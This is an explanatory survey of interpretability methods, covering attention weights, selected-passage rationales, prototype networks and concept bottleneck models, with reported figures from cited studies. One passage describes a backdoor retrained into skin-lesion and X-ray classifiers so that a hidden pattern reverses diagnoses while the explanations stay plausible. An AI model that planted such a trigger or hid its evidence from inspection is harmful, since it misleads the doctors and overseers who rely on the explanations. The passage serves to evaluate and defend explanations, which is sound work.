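They also trained complete networks to reproduce the original's predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each review separately. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 out of a possible 0.69.

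The best evidence for attention in "Attention is not not Explanation" comes from giving the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. On one of the four datasets, about types of anemia, the different weights worked just as well as the originals.

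The result shows that learned weights tend to mark words that help predict the label. It does not show that the original network relied on those words, because the simple network could benefit from them even if the original did not use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their findings should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". They saw no reason for someone who wants a plausible highlight of relevant words to give up attention.

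### When the output does not determine the weights

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for long texts, different attention weights can generally produce the same output in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. Suppose the row vector a contains the weights for one position and the rows of a matrix T are the value vectors, so that the output is aT. If a nonzero vector n satisfies nT = 0, then (a + n)T = aT, so adding n to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Such vectors exist whenever the text has more words than the value vectors have independent dimensions. Each head in BERT has 64 dimensions, so a text of 128 words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words) has at least 64 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Requiring the weights to sum to one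 removes only one of these directions. The weights must also stay non-negative, but small enough changes almost always meet that condition.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three words have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) both give (½, ½), because the third vector is the average of the other two. Yet the first set of weights puts most of the attention on the third word, and the second puts none there.

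Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect and called the rest effective attention. In the example, the ineffective direction is n = (1, 1, −2), and subtracting the weights' component along it leaves (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in both cases. In BERT's middle layers, effective attention no longer peaks on the separating marker, which fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. But effective attention can contain negative numbers, so it can't be read as a set of shares.

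The proof is open to Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier objection because it does not require that the head could have produced the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds this requirement, counting an alternative only if the head's own score computation can generate it.

### Attention in current models

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) measured how much removing part of the source text lowers the probability of a sentence that a language model generated. The attention weight averaged over all heads predicted this drop poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier work had found such averages accurate for some models. In one answer about field goals in a football game, one head attended to the distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

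They therefore learned a coefficient θₕ for each head h and computed

score of a passage = Σ θₕ × (attention of head h to the passage),

with the coefficients chosen so that the scores predict the effects of removing text. This took 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. On new texts, the scores were about as accurate as methods that need dozens of removals for every text, and computing them took less than half as long as one run of the model.

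Attention weights therefore contain usable information, but researchers needed removal experiments to learn which heads to trust. The resulting scores are closer to a post-hoc explanation made from attention weights than to one the model provides itself.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It divided each image into 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. In different versions of the medical model MedGemma, the rank correlation between attention and this shift ranged from −0.17 to −0.05, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. On a second dataset, the correlation was about +0.06. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so even the patches with the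 most attention had almost no effect on its answers.

They also compared the attention maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the relevant findings. The basic MedGemma model's attention covered 3.7 percent of the radiologists' boxes and 5.2 percent of boxes placed at random far away. These maps average the weights over heads and layers, which had failed for Phi-3.5-mini, so individual heads might do better. Attention rollout, a more elaborate method, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to follow information through the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two methods that have become standard for transformers. In the X-ray test, rollout's correlations with the size of the effect were also negative, between −0.18 and −0.26.

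Recent papers still differ on whether to use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) rejects attention maps for tissue images because patches with low weights can still contribute substantially to the prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that inspecting attention weights without intervening cannot establish what caused an output.

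### Predicting from a selected passage

Jain and Wallace pointed to a stricter alternative, in which the network keeps a small part of the input and discards the rest. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had built such a model from two networks trained together. A selector reads the whole text, gives each word a probability and draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for it. A predictor receives only the words that the selector keeps, and these words are the rationale. The training data contain no examples of good rationales. Training minimizes the average of

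prediction error + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where zₜ is the selector's choice for word t. The λ₁ term charges for every word kept, and the λ₂ term charges for every switch between keeping and dropping. Three neighboring words in the middle of a review cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three isolated words cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so the selector has a reason to choose phrases.

Like the hard splits of a decision tree, the choice between 0 and 1 gives no gradient. Lei and colleagues worked around this by sampling. For each text they drew a few selections z, computed the cost of each one and estimated the gradient as the average of

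cost(z) × ∇ log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability that the selector gave to that selection. Following this gradient downhill makes expensive selections less likely relative to cheap ones. Later models often use Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and uses a smooth approximation of the hard choice to calculate gradients. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes this as the usual practice.

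Lei and colleagues tested their model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Of the words it selected for appearance, 96.3 percent came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for an attention model restricted to about the same number of words. For palate, the figures were 80.2 and 65.3 percent. Before training, however, they had to pick out reviews whose ratings differed between aspects, because reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others. A model trained on all the reviews could have predicted the appearance rating from a remark about the smell.

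These percentages measure only plausibility. The argument for faithfulness is that the predictor receives only the selected words, so it cannot use any others. But the selector reads the entire text, and it is as opaque as any other deep network.

### How a selection can give away the label

For the reviews "the film has a great cast" and "the film has a dull plot", a useful selector would keep "great" and "dull". Another selector could classify each review from its full text, then keep "a" if the review is positive and "the" if it is negative. The predictor would soon learn this code. Both selectors keep one word per review and allow perfect predictions, so the training objective does not distinguish between them.

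For some reviews, the length penalty, which is supposed to make rationales readable, even favors the code. In "not a dull film", a meaningful rationale needs both "not" and "dull", whereas the code still needs only "a", so the selector incurs a smaller penalty for choosing the meaningless word.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector and predictor trained together under such a penalty keep at most one feature at the optimum. When the label is uncertain, the selection can also encode how uncertain it is.

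Their demonstration used L2X, a method that jointly trains a selector and a predictor to explain which features matter. When the selector kept only one pixel of each handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96 percent of the digits correctly. One pixel reveals very little about the digit, so the selector must have already classified the image and encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

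Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose an image and include only that image in the rationale. The predictor can then infer the level from which image it receives. A doctor reading the rationale would not learn that troponin affected every prediction.

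### Attempts to prevent the code

Training a new predictor on the selected passages does not reveal the problem, because the new predictor can also learn the code. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with each feature randomly deleted with probability one half. These deletions are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. If it cannot predict the label from a selection that worked for the original predictor, the selection probably contained a code. Their method REAL-X trains the selector with a predictor of this kind, so that a code brings no benefit. In their tests, which included chest X-rays judged by radiologists, REAL-X had advantages over joint training.

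The guarantee assumes a perfectly trained evaluator. If an evaluator is trained on digits with about half of their 784 pixels, its training data will almost never include a digit with a single pixel, so its evaluation of very short rationales depends on how well it extrapolates. LIME has the same weakness with its blacked-out photographs.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes other remedies. 3PLAYER adds a second predictor whose only input is the words the selector dropped. In the film reviews, those words would include "great" and "dull", a sign that the rationale had missed the evidence. A2R gives the predictor information from the full text through soft attention weights, and G-RAT adds a module that guides the selection.

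These additions have not made the approach reliable. The same paper reports that pretrained language models produced poor rationales in recent experiments with such frameworks. One possible reason is that a more capable selector can more easily predict the label before it chooses any words.

### Selecting part of a graph

Ji and colleagues describe networks that apply the same idea to graphs. From a molecule, for example, they extract a subgraph, such as a group of connected atoms, and predict from that. Some of these networks limit the information in the subgraph instead of counting its atoms. Training maximizes

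I(S; y) − β · I(S; x),

where S is the subgraph, y is the label and x is the whole graph. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the price of each bit about the molecule.

This objective can also reward a code. Suppose that half of all molecules are toxic and that each toxic molecule contains one of four equally common harmful groups of atoms. If a selector keeps the harmful group in toxic molecules and nothing in harmless ones, its selection carries 1 bit of information about toxicity and 2 bits about the molecule, because it also shows which group is present. That selection scores 1 − 2β. If a selector instead keeps a lone carbon atom for toxic molecules and a lone hydrogen atom for harmless ones, its selection carries 1 bit about each and scores 1 − β. This code scores higher for any positive β, and no selection can beat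 it when β is below 1. Training only approximates the objective and may never arrive at the code.

Graph networks can also pass on hidden information through their atom vectors, which they update several times with information from neighboring atoms. If the predictor receives vectors computed on the whole molecule, the vector of a single selected atom can contain a good deal of information about atoms outside the selection. To prevent this, the predictor has to recompute the vectors from the selected subgraph alone. Recomputing them does not prevent the carbon-and-hydrogen code, which depends only on which atom the selector keeps.

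Artificial molecules can expose such a code when the atoms that determine the label are known, because a lone carbon atom would overlap poorly with the true group. Groß and colleagues used molecules of this kind to test B-cos networks. For real molecules, chemists often don't know the right atoms, but they could train a predictor on random subgraphs, similar to EVAL-X, and use it to check whether the selected atoms are informative on their own.

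## How do prototype networks explain by comparison with examples?

Prototype networks match parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and display the pairs side by side. This shows what the network compared each part with, which a rationale doesn't. The explanation for a western grebe might be that its neck looks like the neck of a western grebe in the training data. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network). Anyone can check how ProtoPNet's similarity scores add up to a prediction, but two parts with a high score may not look alike to a person, because the score depends on an opaque encoder.

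### From patches to a score sheet

ProtoPNet passes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through a standard image encoder, which outputs a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and Chen and colleagues treat this vector as the representation of one patch of the photograph. The prototype layer contains ten reference vectors for each class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. For every prototype and every patch, the layer computes the squared distance d² between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity:

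similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors coincide. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is about 9.21 for a perfect match, 2.40 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.69 at 1 and 0.22 at 4. The layer keeps only the highest of a prototype's 49 similarities, so the score doesn't depend on where in the photograph the matching part appears.

The last layer is a weighted sum that works like a score sheet. In this invented example with two species, each similarity counts fully toward the prototype's own species and minus one half toward the other:

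| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity | Western grebe | Horned grebe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western grebe, neck | 0.1 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| Western grebe, beak | 1 | 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| Horned grebe, ear tufts | 4 | 0.22 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Horned grebe, flank | 4 | 0.22 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Total | | | 2.9 | −1.1 |

The network predicts western grebe, mostly because of the neck. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched a head prototype of its species with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a score of 4.392.

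### Three training stages

In the first stage, the score sheet keeps its weights of 1 and −0.5 while the encoder and the prototypes change. Training minimizes the average of

classification error + λ₁ · D(own) − λ₂ · D(other),

where D(own) is the smallest squared distance between any patch of the photograph and any prototype of the correct class. D(other) is the same quantity for the prototypes of all other classes. Patches therefore gather around prototypes of their own species and move away from the rest.

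After this stage, a prototype is still a list of numbers that nobody can look at. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its class, so that every prototype has a real patch to display. Because this moves the prototypes, it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a correct prediction survives if its lead over the runner-up is at least

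2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes move. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, however small the move. The theorem says nothing about closer decisions.

The third stage adjusts only the weights in the score sheet, keeping the encoder and the prototypes fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between each species and the prototypes of other species toward zero. Chen and colleagues use it to discourage arguments by elimination, such as calling a bird a western grebe because it lacks a horned grebe's tufts. With those weights at exactly zero, the scores in the example become 3.1 and 0.4.

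To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the prototype's 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 percent of values.

### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers on photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two of the six encoders they tried and less accurate with four. The largest gain was from 75.1 to 78.0 percent, and the largest loss was from 81.5 to 78.0 percent. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent but gave readers three times as many prototypes to examine. On uncropped photographs, three individual ProtoPNets reached between 72.7 and 75.7 percent, and their combination 80.8 percent. On photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPNet came within 3 points of the ordinary classifiers, and a combination of three networks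 reached 91.4 percent.

These figures may be slightly too high. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, inspected the published code and found that accuracy on the test photographs had influenced training. The code for the successors they reviewed didn't use separate validation data either.

### Fewer and clearer prototypes

Two thousand prototypes are too many to inspect comfortably, and many of them are duplicates. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of prototype networks, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) attribute the duplicates to the fixed number of prototypes per class, since some parts distinguish groups of species rather than single species. Several successors therefore share prototypes between classes. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, while ProtoPool keeps a common pool and learns which prototypes each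 class should use. In the comparison by Carmichael and colleagues, ProtoPool had 202 prototypes and 81.5 percent accuracy on cropped bird images.

ProtoTree also shares prototypes but replaces the score sheet with a decision tree. Each node holds one prototype and computes the similarity exp(−d²), which is 0.90 for a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.02 for a squared distance of 4. The node sends this share of the probability down the "present" branch and the rest down the "absent" branch. Because the split is gradual, the tree and its encoder can be trained together. A person can follow the most probable path and see which parts the network found or missed. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) trained a ProtoTree that reached 83.1 percent accuracy on uncropped bird images (*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*).

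PIP-Net is designed to give explanations that use only a few prototypes. At each position of the grid, it assigns the prototypes values that sum to 1, and a prototype's presence score is its highest value across all positions. The weights from prototypes to classes can't be negative, and a penalty drives most of them to zero. Before PIP-Net learns the classes, it is trained on pairs of altered versions of the same photograph to assign matching patches to the same prototype. This is meant to prevent patches that look different to people from sharing a prototype. PIP-Net has no projection stage, so its prototypes don't have to coincide with any real patch.

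If PIP-Net finds none of its prototypes in an image, all class scores should stay near zero, and the network can abstain. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, could not reproduce this behavior. They trained PIP-Nets on photographs of skin lesions and on bone X-rays, then tested them on pictures of birds. On average, the networks treated about 65 percent of the birds as familiar input, and they never abstained.

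A single example patch also does not show which of its properties produced the match. A red patch with a curved edge could match because of its color or its edge. One extension of ProtoPool shows several patches for each prototype so that a reader can look for what they have in common, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that the reader still has to guess the shared property. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a test that changes the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and records how much the similarity falls. LucidPPN, a later design, processes color separately from shape and texture, so its explanations distinguish color from shape and texture without an extra test.

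### Prototypes on vision foundation models

Recent designs start from vision foundation models, large image encoders trained on broad collections of images and reused for many tasks. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) use DINO encoders, which learn without labels and whose patch vectors already separate object parts fairly well. They want to stop several prototypes from covering the same part. In one of their examples from an earlier network, three of the four most active prototypes fell on overlapping areas near a bird's wing, and none covered the legs or tail.

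Their method removes background patches and assigns each remaining patch to one of several clusters for its species, which must all be about the same size. Each prototype moves toward the average of its cluster. They then freeze the prototypes and train a few layers added to the encoder. The equal-size rule prevents one cluster from absorbing all the patches, but it suits birds poorly because a beak covers far fewer patches than a wing.

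*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the whole encoder unchanged. It first learns a codebook of prototypes without class labels, by repeatedly assigning each patch vector to the most similar prototype and moving that prototype toward its patches. A head similar to PIP-Net's then learns which prototypes count toward which class. Training takes little compute because only the codebook and the head change, and the method also works on ImageNet, where earlier prototype networks had performed poorly. On birds, ProtoQuant reached 82.5 percent accuracy with a ResNet-50 encoder, compared with 84.5 percent for the ordinary classifier. On flowers, it reached 95.4 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for the ordinary classifier. Each prototype approximates an average of many patches, so its connection to the training data is looser than with ProtoPNet's projection, though Janusz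 and colleagues still describe the prototypes as grounded in that data.

### Does the matched part look like the prototype?

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations are interpretable only if the network's measure of patch similarity matches people's. They tested whether patches the network rates as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

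In the first experiment, they tried to make the network match a prototype with a part that looks nothing like it. They took correctly classified photographs of birds and added noise too faint to see, changing no color value by more than 8 steps out of 255. They chose the noise to lower a prototype's similarity at its original location and raise it somewhere else. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with a higher similarity score. They counted an attack as successful if it moved any of the five most similar prototypes to a different place. The attack succeeded on 99.5 percent of 200 photographs with one encoder and on 93.0 percent with another.

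To fix this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the networks on photographs with this kind of noise added. The attack's success rates fell to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species as they were. This requires no attacker, because a similar mix could arise by accident when training photographs come from different sources. People barely notice the compression, but it became a clue to the species. With one encoder, accuracy was 82.14 percent on test photographs compressed in the same pattern and 46.12 percent on the originals. When they removed the compression from a photograph, its similarity to the best-matching prototype often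 dropped sharply. The explanation showed a matching part of a bird but did not indicate that compression affected the match.

An easy fix here was to compress each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species. The same encoder then reached 77.70 percent accuracy on original photographs and 76.58 percent on compressed ones. The similarity scores also became much steadier, though the problem did not disappear completely. This fix works only for a disturbance that the developer already suspects.

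Baniecki and Biecek went further and replaced the prototypes themselves. They trained ProtoViT, a recent prototype network with a vision transformer as its encoder, to recognize birds. They then swapped every prototype for the closest patch vector from a collection of car photographs and retrained the score sheet. Accuracy fell from 87.2 to 85.7 percent with one encoder, from 86.1 to 83.6 percent with a second and from 84.5 to 77.8 percent with the smallest. For a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important evidence was now the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

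Patches from other bird species gave hardly better accuracy than patches from cars, reaching 85.6 percent with the most accurate encoder. One possible explanation is that prototypes work like landmarks. A sailor can determine a ship's position from its distances to a few known towers, whatever the towers look like. Similarities to 2,000 reference vectors may likewise contain enough information to tell the species apart, whether the vectors come from birds or cars. The explanation "this eye looks like that headlight" would then correctly describe the network's arithmetic, but a person would learn nothing about birds from it.

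This attack relies on projection, so it doesn't apply to PIP-Net, which has no projection stage. Baniecki and Biecek instead attacked PIP-Net with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker with control over training adds to a model. They retrained networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small pattern in a corner of the image reversed the diagnosis. In one version, the retraining also kept the explanation of the altered image close to the original. In another, it let the explanation shift to other parts of the image, away from the pattern. About 85 percent of the attacks changed the prediction, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by at most 5 points. Since PIP-Net's prediction is a weighted sum of presence scores, some of those scores must have changed, but a doctor looking at the highlighted patches might not notice.

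### Is the highlighted region the one that mattered?

ProtoPNet's similarity score can depend on pixels outside the rectangle it displays. Image encoders mix information between positions, as text and graph encoders do, so a patch vector in the last grid can depend on a large part of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most of the encoders prototype networks had used, every patch vector depended on the entire photograph. Even in the encoder with the lowest figure, a patch vector depended on about 70 percent of the pixels on average. The rectangle around the top 5 percent of the similarity map therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the match.

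In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much pixels outside the matched region affect a prototype's similarity score. For each test photograph, they drew a box around the region that best matched the most similar prototype, then changed only pixels outside the box to lower the similarity as much as possible. If the explanation were accurate, the similarity would stay the same. In ProtoPNet, it fell by an average of 23.7 percent, and classification accuracy fell by 8.2 points.

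Their repair has two parts. During training, the network processes each photograph a second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and it incurs a penalty if the similarity map changes. They also cover random rectangles of the training photographs with gray or noise. The table gives the results for the best combination of the two in each network. (TesNet measures similarity by projecting patch vectors onto the prototypes instead of by distance.)

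| Network | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before and after the changes | Fall in similarity with repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4 → 68.2 | 1.7% | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6 → 75.8 | 0.1% | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8 → 76.0 | 8.4% | 81.2 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5 → 70.4 | 1.7% | 82.9 → 78.0 |

The repair did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, though the second pass lengthened training by about 40 percent. For ProtoPNet, the random rectangles alone reduced the fall in similarity to 5.0 percent, while ProtoPool hardly benefited.

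Janusz and colleagues ran the same test on ProtoQuant. With a transformer encoder, the similarity fell by 0.07 percent and accuracy only from 85.21 to 84.86 percent. They also found that predictions can change even when the similarity barely does. In InfoDisent, another recent design that leaves its encoder unchanged, the similarity fell by only 0.11 percent, but accuracy dropped from 83.66 to 67.21 percent. The pixel changes used to weaken one prototype in this test can also affect others.

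Carmichael and colleagues used the network's design, rather than a penalty, to guarantee that the displayed region is the one a patch vector depends on. Their network, PixPNet, takes its patch vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder, where each vector depends on a limited region, and displays exactly that region. Accuracy on uncropped bird photographs was 75.3 percent when a vector depended on 9.7 percent of the pixels on average, 79.8 percent when it depended on 52.5 percent, and 80.1 percent when it depended on 70.4 percent. The guarantee means little in the more accurate versions, because a region that covers half the photograph can hardly count as a part of a bird. PixPNet also replaces the learned score sheet with a sum of the similarities of a class's own ten prototypes, so a full explanation consists of 10 numbers, compared with 4,000 for ProtoPNet.

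A third approach corrects the display without changing the network. *This looks more like that* (2021) introduced prototypical relevance propagation, which passes a prototype's similarity score backward through the encoder, layer by layer, to the pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared this method with the original displays by deleting the pixels that each ranked highest, up to 2 percent of the photograph. On their scale, a score of 200 means the deletions had no effect on the similarity. ProtoTree's own display scored 196 for its prototypes and 190 for new bird photographs, so the pixels it highlighted hardly affected the similarity. Relevance propagation scored 153 and 130.

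Carmichael and colleagues found less consistent results when they restored pixels to a random image in order of importance. For one encoder, the similarity returned to its original level after they restored 25.4 percent of the pixels in the order given by relevance propagation, compared with 96.8 percent in the order given by ProtoPNet's display. For another, every pixel had to be restored with relevance propagation, which did slightly worse than ProtoPNet's display. Relevance propagation is also a post-hoc method, so using it to locate a network's evidence gives up part of the advantage of a built-in explanation.

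### Background prototypes and debugging by users

Some prototypes represent a bird's surroundings, such as water, rather than the bird itself. Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches closest to a background prototype usually come from several species, so they automatically remove prototypes whose closest patches are mixed in this way. This rule misses backgrounds typical of one species, which are the most likely to cause misclassification.

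A person can recognize a prototype that relies on misleading features by looking at it. Elhadri and colleagues describe two ways to use this. In one, people inspect a trained network's prototypes and remove the ones that rely on such features. In the other, a second model learns from people's ratings which prototypes they prefer, and developers use that model to reweight, replace and retrain the prototypes. Both work only if each prototype stands for one recognizable thing. In ProtoQuant, a user can switch off individual codebook entries without retraining the network.

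All of these methods depend on an accurate display. Xu-Darme and colleagues used outlines of the birds to count how many prototypes, and how many matched patches in new photographs, fell almost entirely on the background. In ProtoTree's own display, 35.4 percent of the prototypes and 51.9 percent of the matched patches did. With relevance propagation, both figures were 0.5 percent, and only one prototype was still on the background. The figures changed less for ProtoPNet, partly because its photographs were cropped. With one encoder, 15.4 percent of its prototypes seemed to show background in the original display and about 10 percent still did with relevance propagation, so some of the bias toward background was real.

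The original display can also hide a real fault, such as a prototype that responds to a watermark. A user who trusted ProtoTree's display and deleted every prototype that seemed to show background would have removed more than a third of the network's prototypes, even though nearly all of the deleted ones were responding to the bird.

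## How do concept bottleneck models work, and where do their concepts come from?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "red eye", from a photograph of an animal, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A user who spots a wrong concept can correct it and recompute the prediction. The named concepts also let a user see which properties the prediction is based on, whereas a prototype network shows only that two image patches match, and the user has to guess which property they share. The model learns to recognize each concept from labeled examples. Expert labels are expensive, and models trained on automatic labels often predict the right class from concepts that don't match their names.

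### Encoder, head and two losses

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an idea that researchers had earlier used to recognize faces and animals. A designer can convert almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that trains each unit to predict its concept. The layers up to and including the resized one form the encoder g, and the rest form the prediction head f.

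Each training example consists of an input x, a label y and a list of true concept values c. The concept loss measures how far g(x) is from c, and the label loss measures how far the prediction is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from inputs, and the head learns to predict labels from the true concept values. The two parts meet only after training.
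- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions, so it can adapt to the encoder's typical mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing label loss + λ · concept loss. A small λ lets the encoder shift its concept values toward whatever helps to predict the label.

### Knee X-rays and birds

The first task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had rated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, in each of the 36,369 examples. The second task was to name the species in the bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues used, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing color and beak shape. The table gives the errors on test data. For X-rays they are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance from the true value.

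| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

A standard network has no concept units, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors by training linear probes afterwards, which are small models that read each concept from the network's layers. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On birds, the best bottleneck model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's.

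The low concept error on birds is less impressive because of how the concepts were labeled. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings", even in photographs that didn't show the wings. An encoder could therefore score well by recognizing the species and outputting its usual attributes. The X-ray labels don't have this problem because they describe each image separately.

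In a further experiment, Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7 percent of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2 and 49.6 percent. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against several backgrounds during training and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

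### Correcting a concept

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses three concepts and a linear head to tell two species apart:

score(western grebe) = 1 × red eye + 3 × long white neck − 1 × ear tufts

score(horned grebe) = 1 × red eye − 1 × long white neck + 3 × ear tufts

The photograph shows a western grebe in front of some reeds. The encoder outputs 0.9 for the red eye, 0.7 for the long white neck and, because of the reeds, a mistaken 0.8 for ear tufts. The scores are 0.9 + 2.1 − 0.8 = 2.2 for the western grebe and 0.9 − 0.7 + 2.4 = 2.6 for the horned grebe, so the model wrongly predicts horned grebe. A birdwatcher sees that the bird has no ear tufts and sets that value to 0. The scores become 3.0 and 0.2, and the prediction changes to western grebe.

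This intervention changes a value inside the model, not a fact about the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but a model can use it as evidence, so correcting a wrong value for swelling can improve the predicted arthritis grade.

They tested interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset, without involving any users. On X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they replaced related concepts together, such as all possible wing colors, and only where the photograph showed the relevant part. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, partly because they chose the groups at random. These results assume that the person correcting the model makes no mistakes.

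The training scheme mattered more for interventions than for ordinary accuracy. Once all ten X-ray concepts were set to their true values, the independent model had the lowest error, because its head had learned from true values. The other two heads had learned from the encoder's predictions, which are distributed differently. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight in the X-ray task, corrections slightly increased the error. Interventions also worked less well with a linear head than with a small three-layer network, although both were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference between the heads.

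In the sequential and joint bird models, the head receives raw scores called logits instead of probabilities. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and no particular logit means "absent". To mark a concept as absent, Koh and colleagues therefore set its logit to the 5th percentile of its training values, and to mark it as present, they used the 95th. When they gave the head of a joint model probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without interventions rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

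### When one number per concept is too little

A short list of concepts may not contain enough information for the task. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a test on celebrity photographs with 256 classes and only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such concepts have 64 possible combinations, so a model that passes on only "yes" or "no" can tell at most 64 classes apart. Passing on probabilities gives the head more information, but some of it may be information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage.

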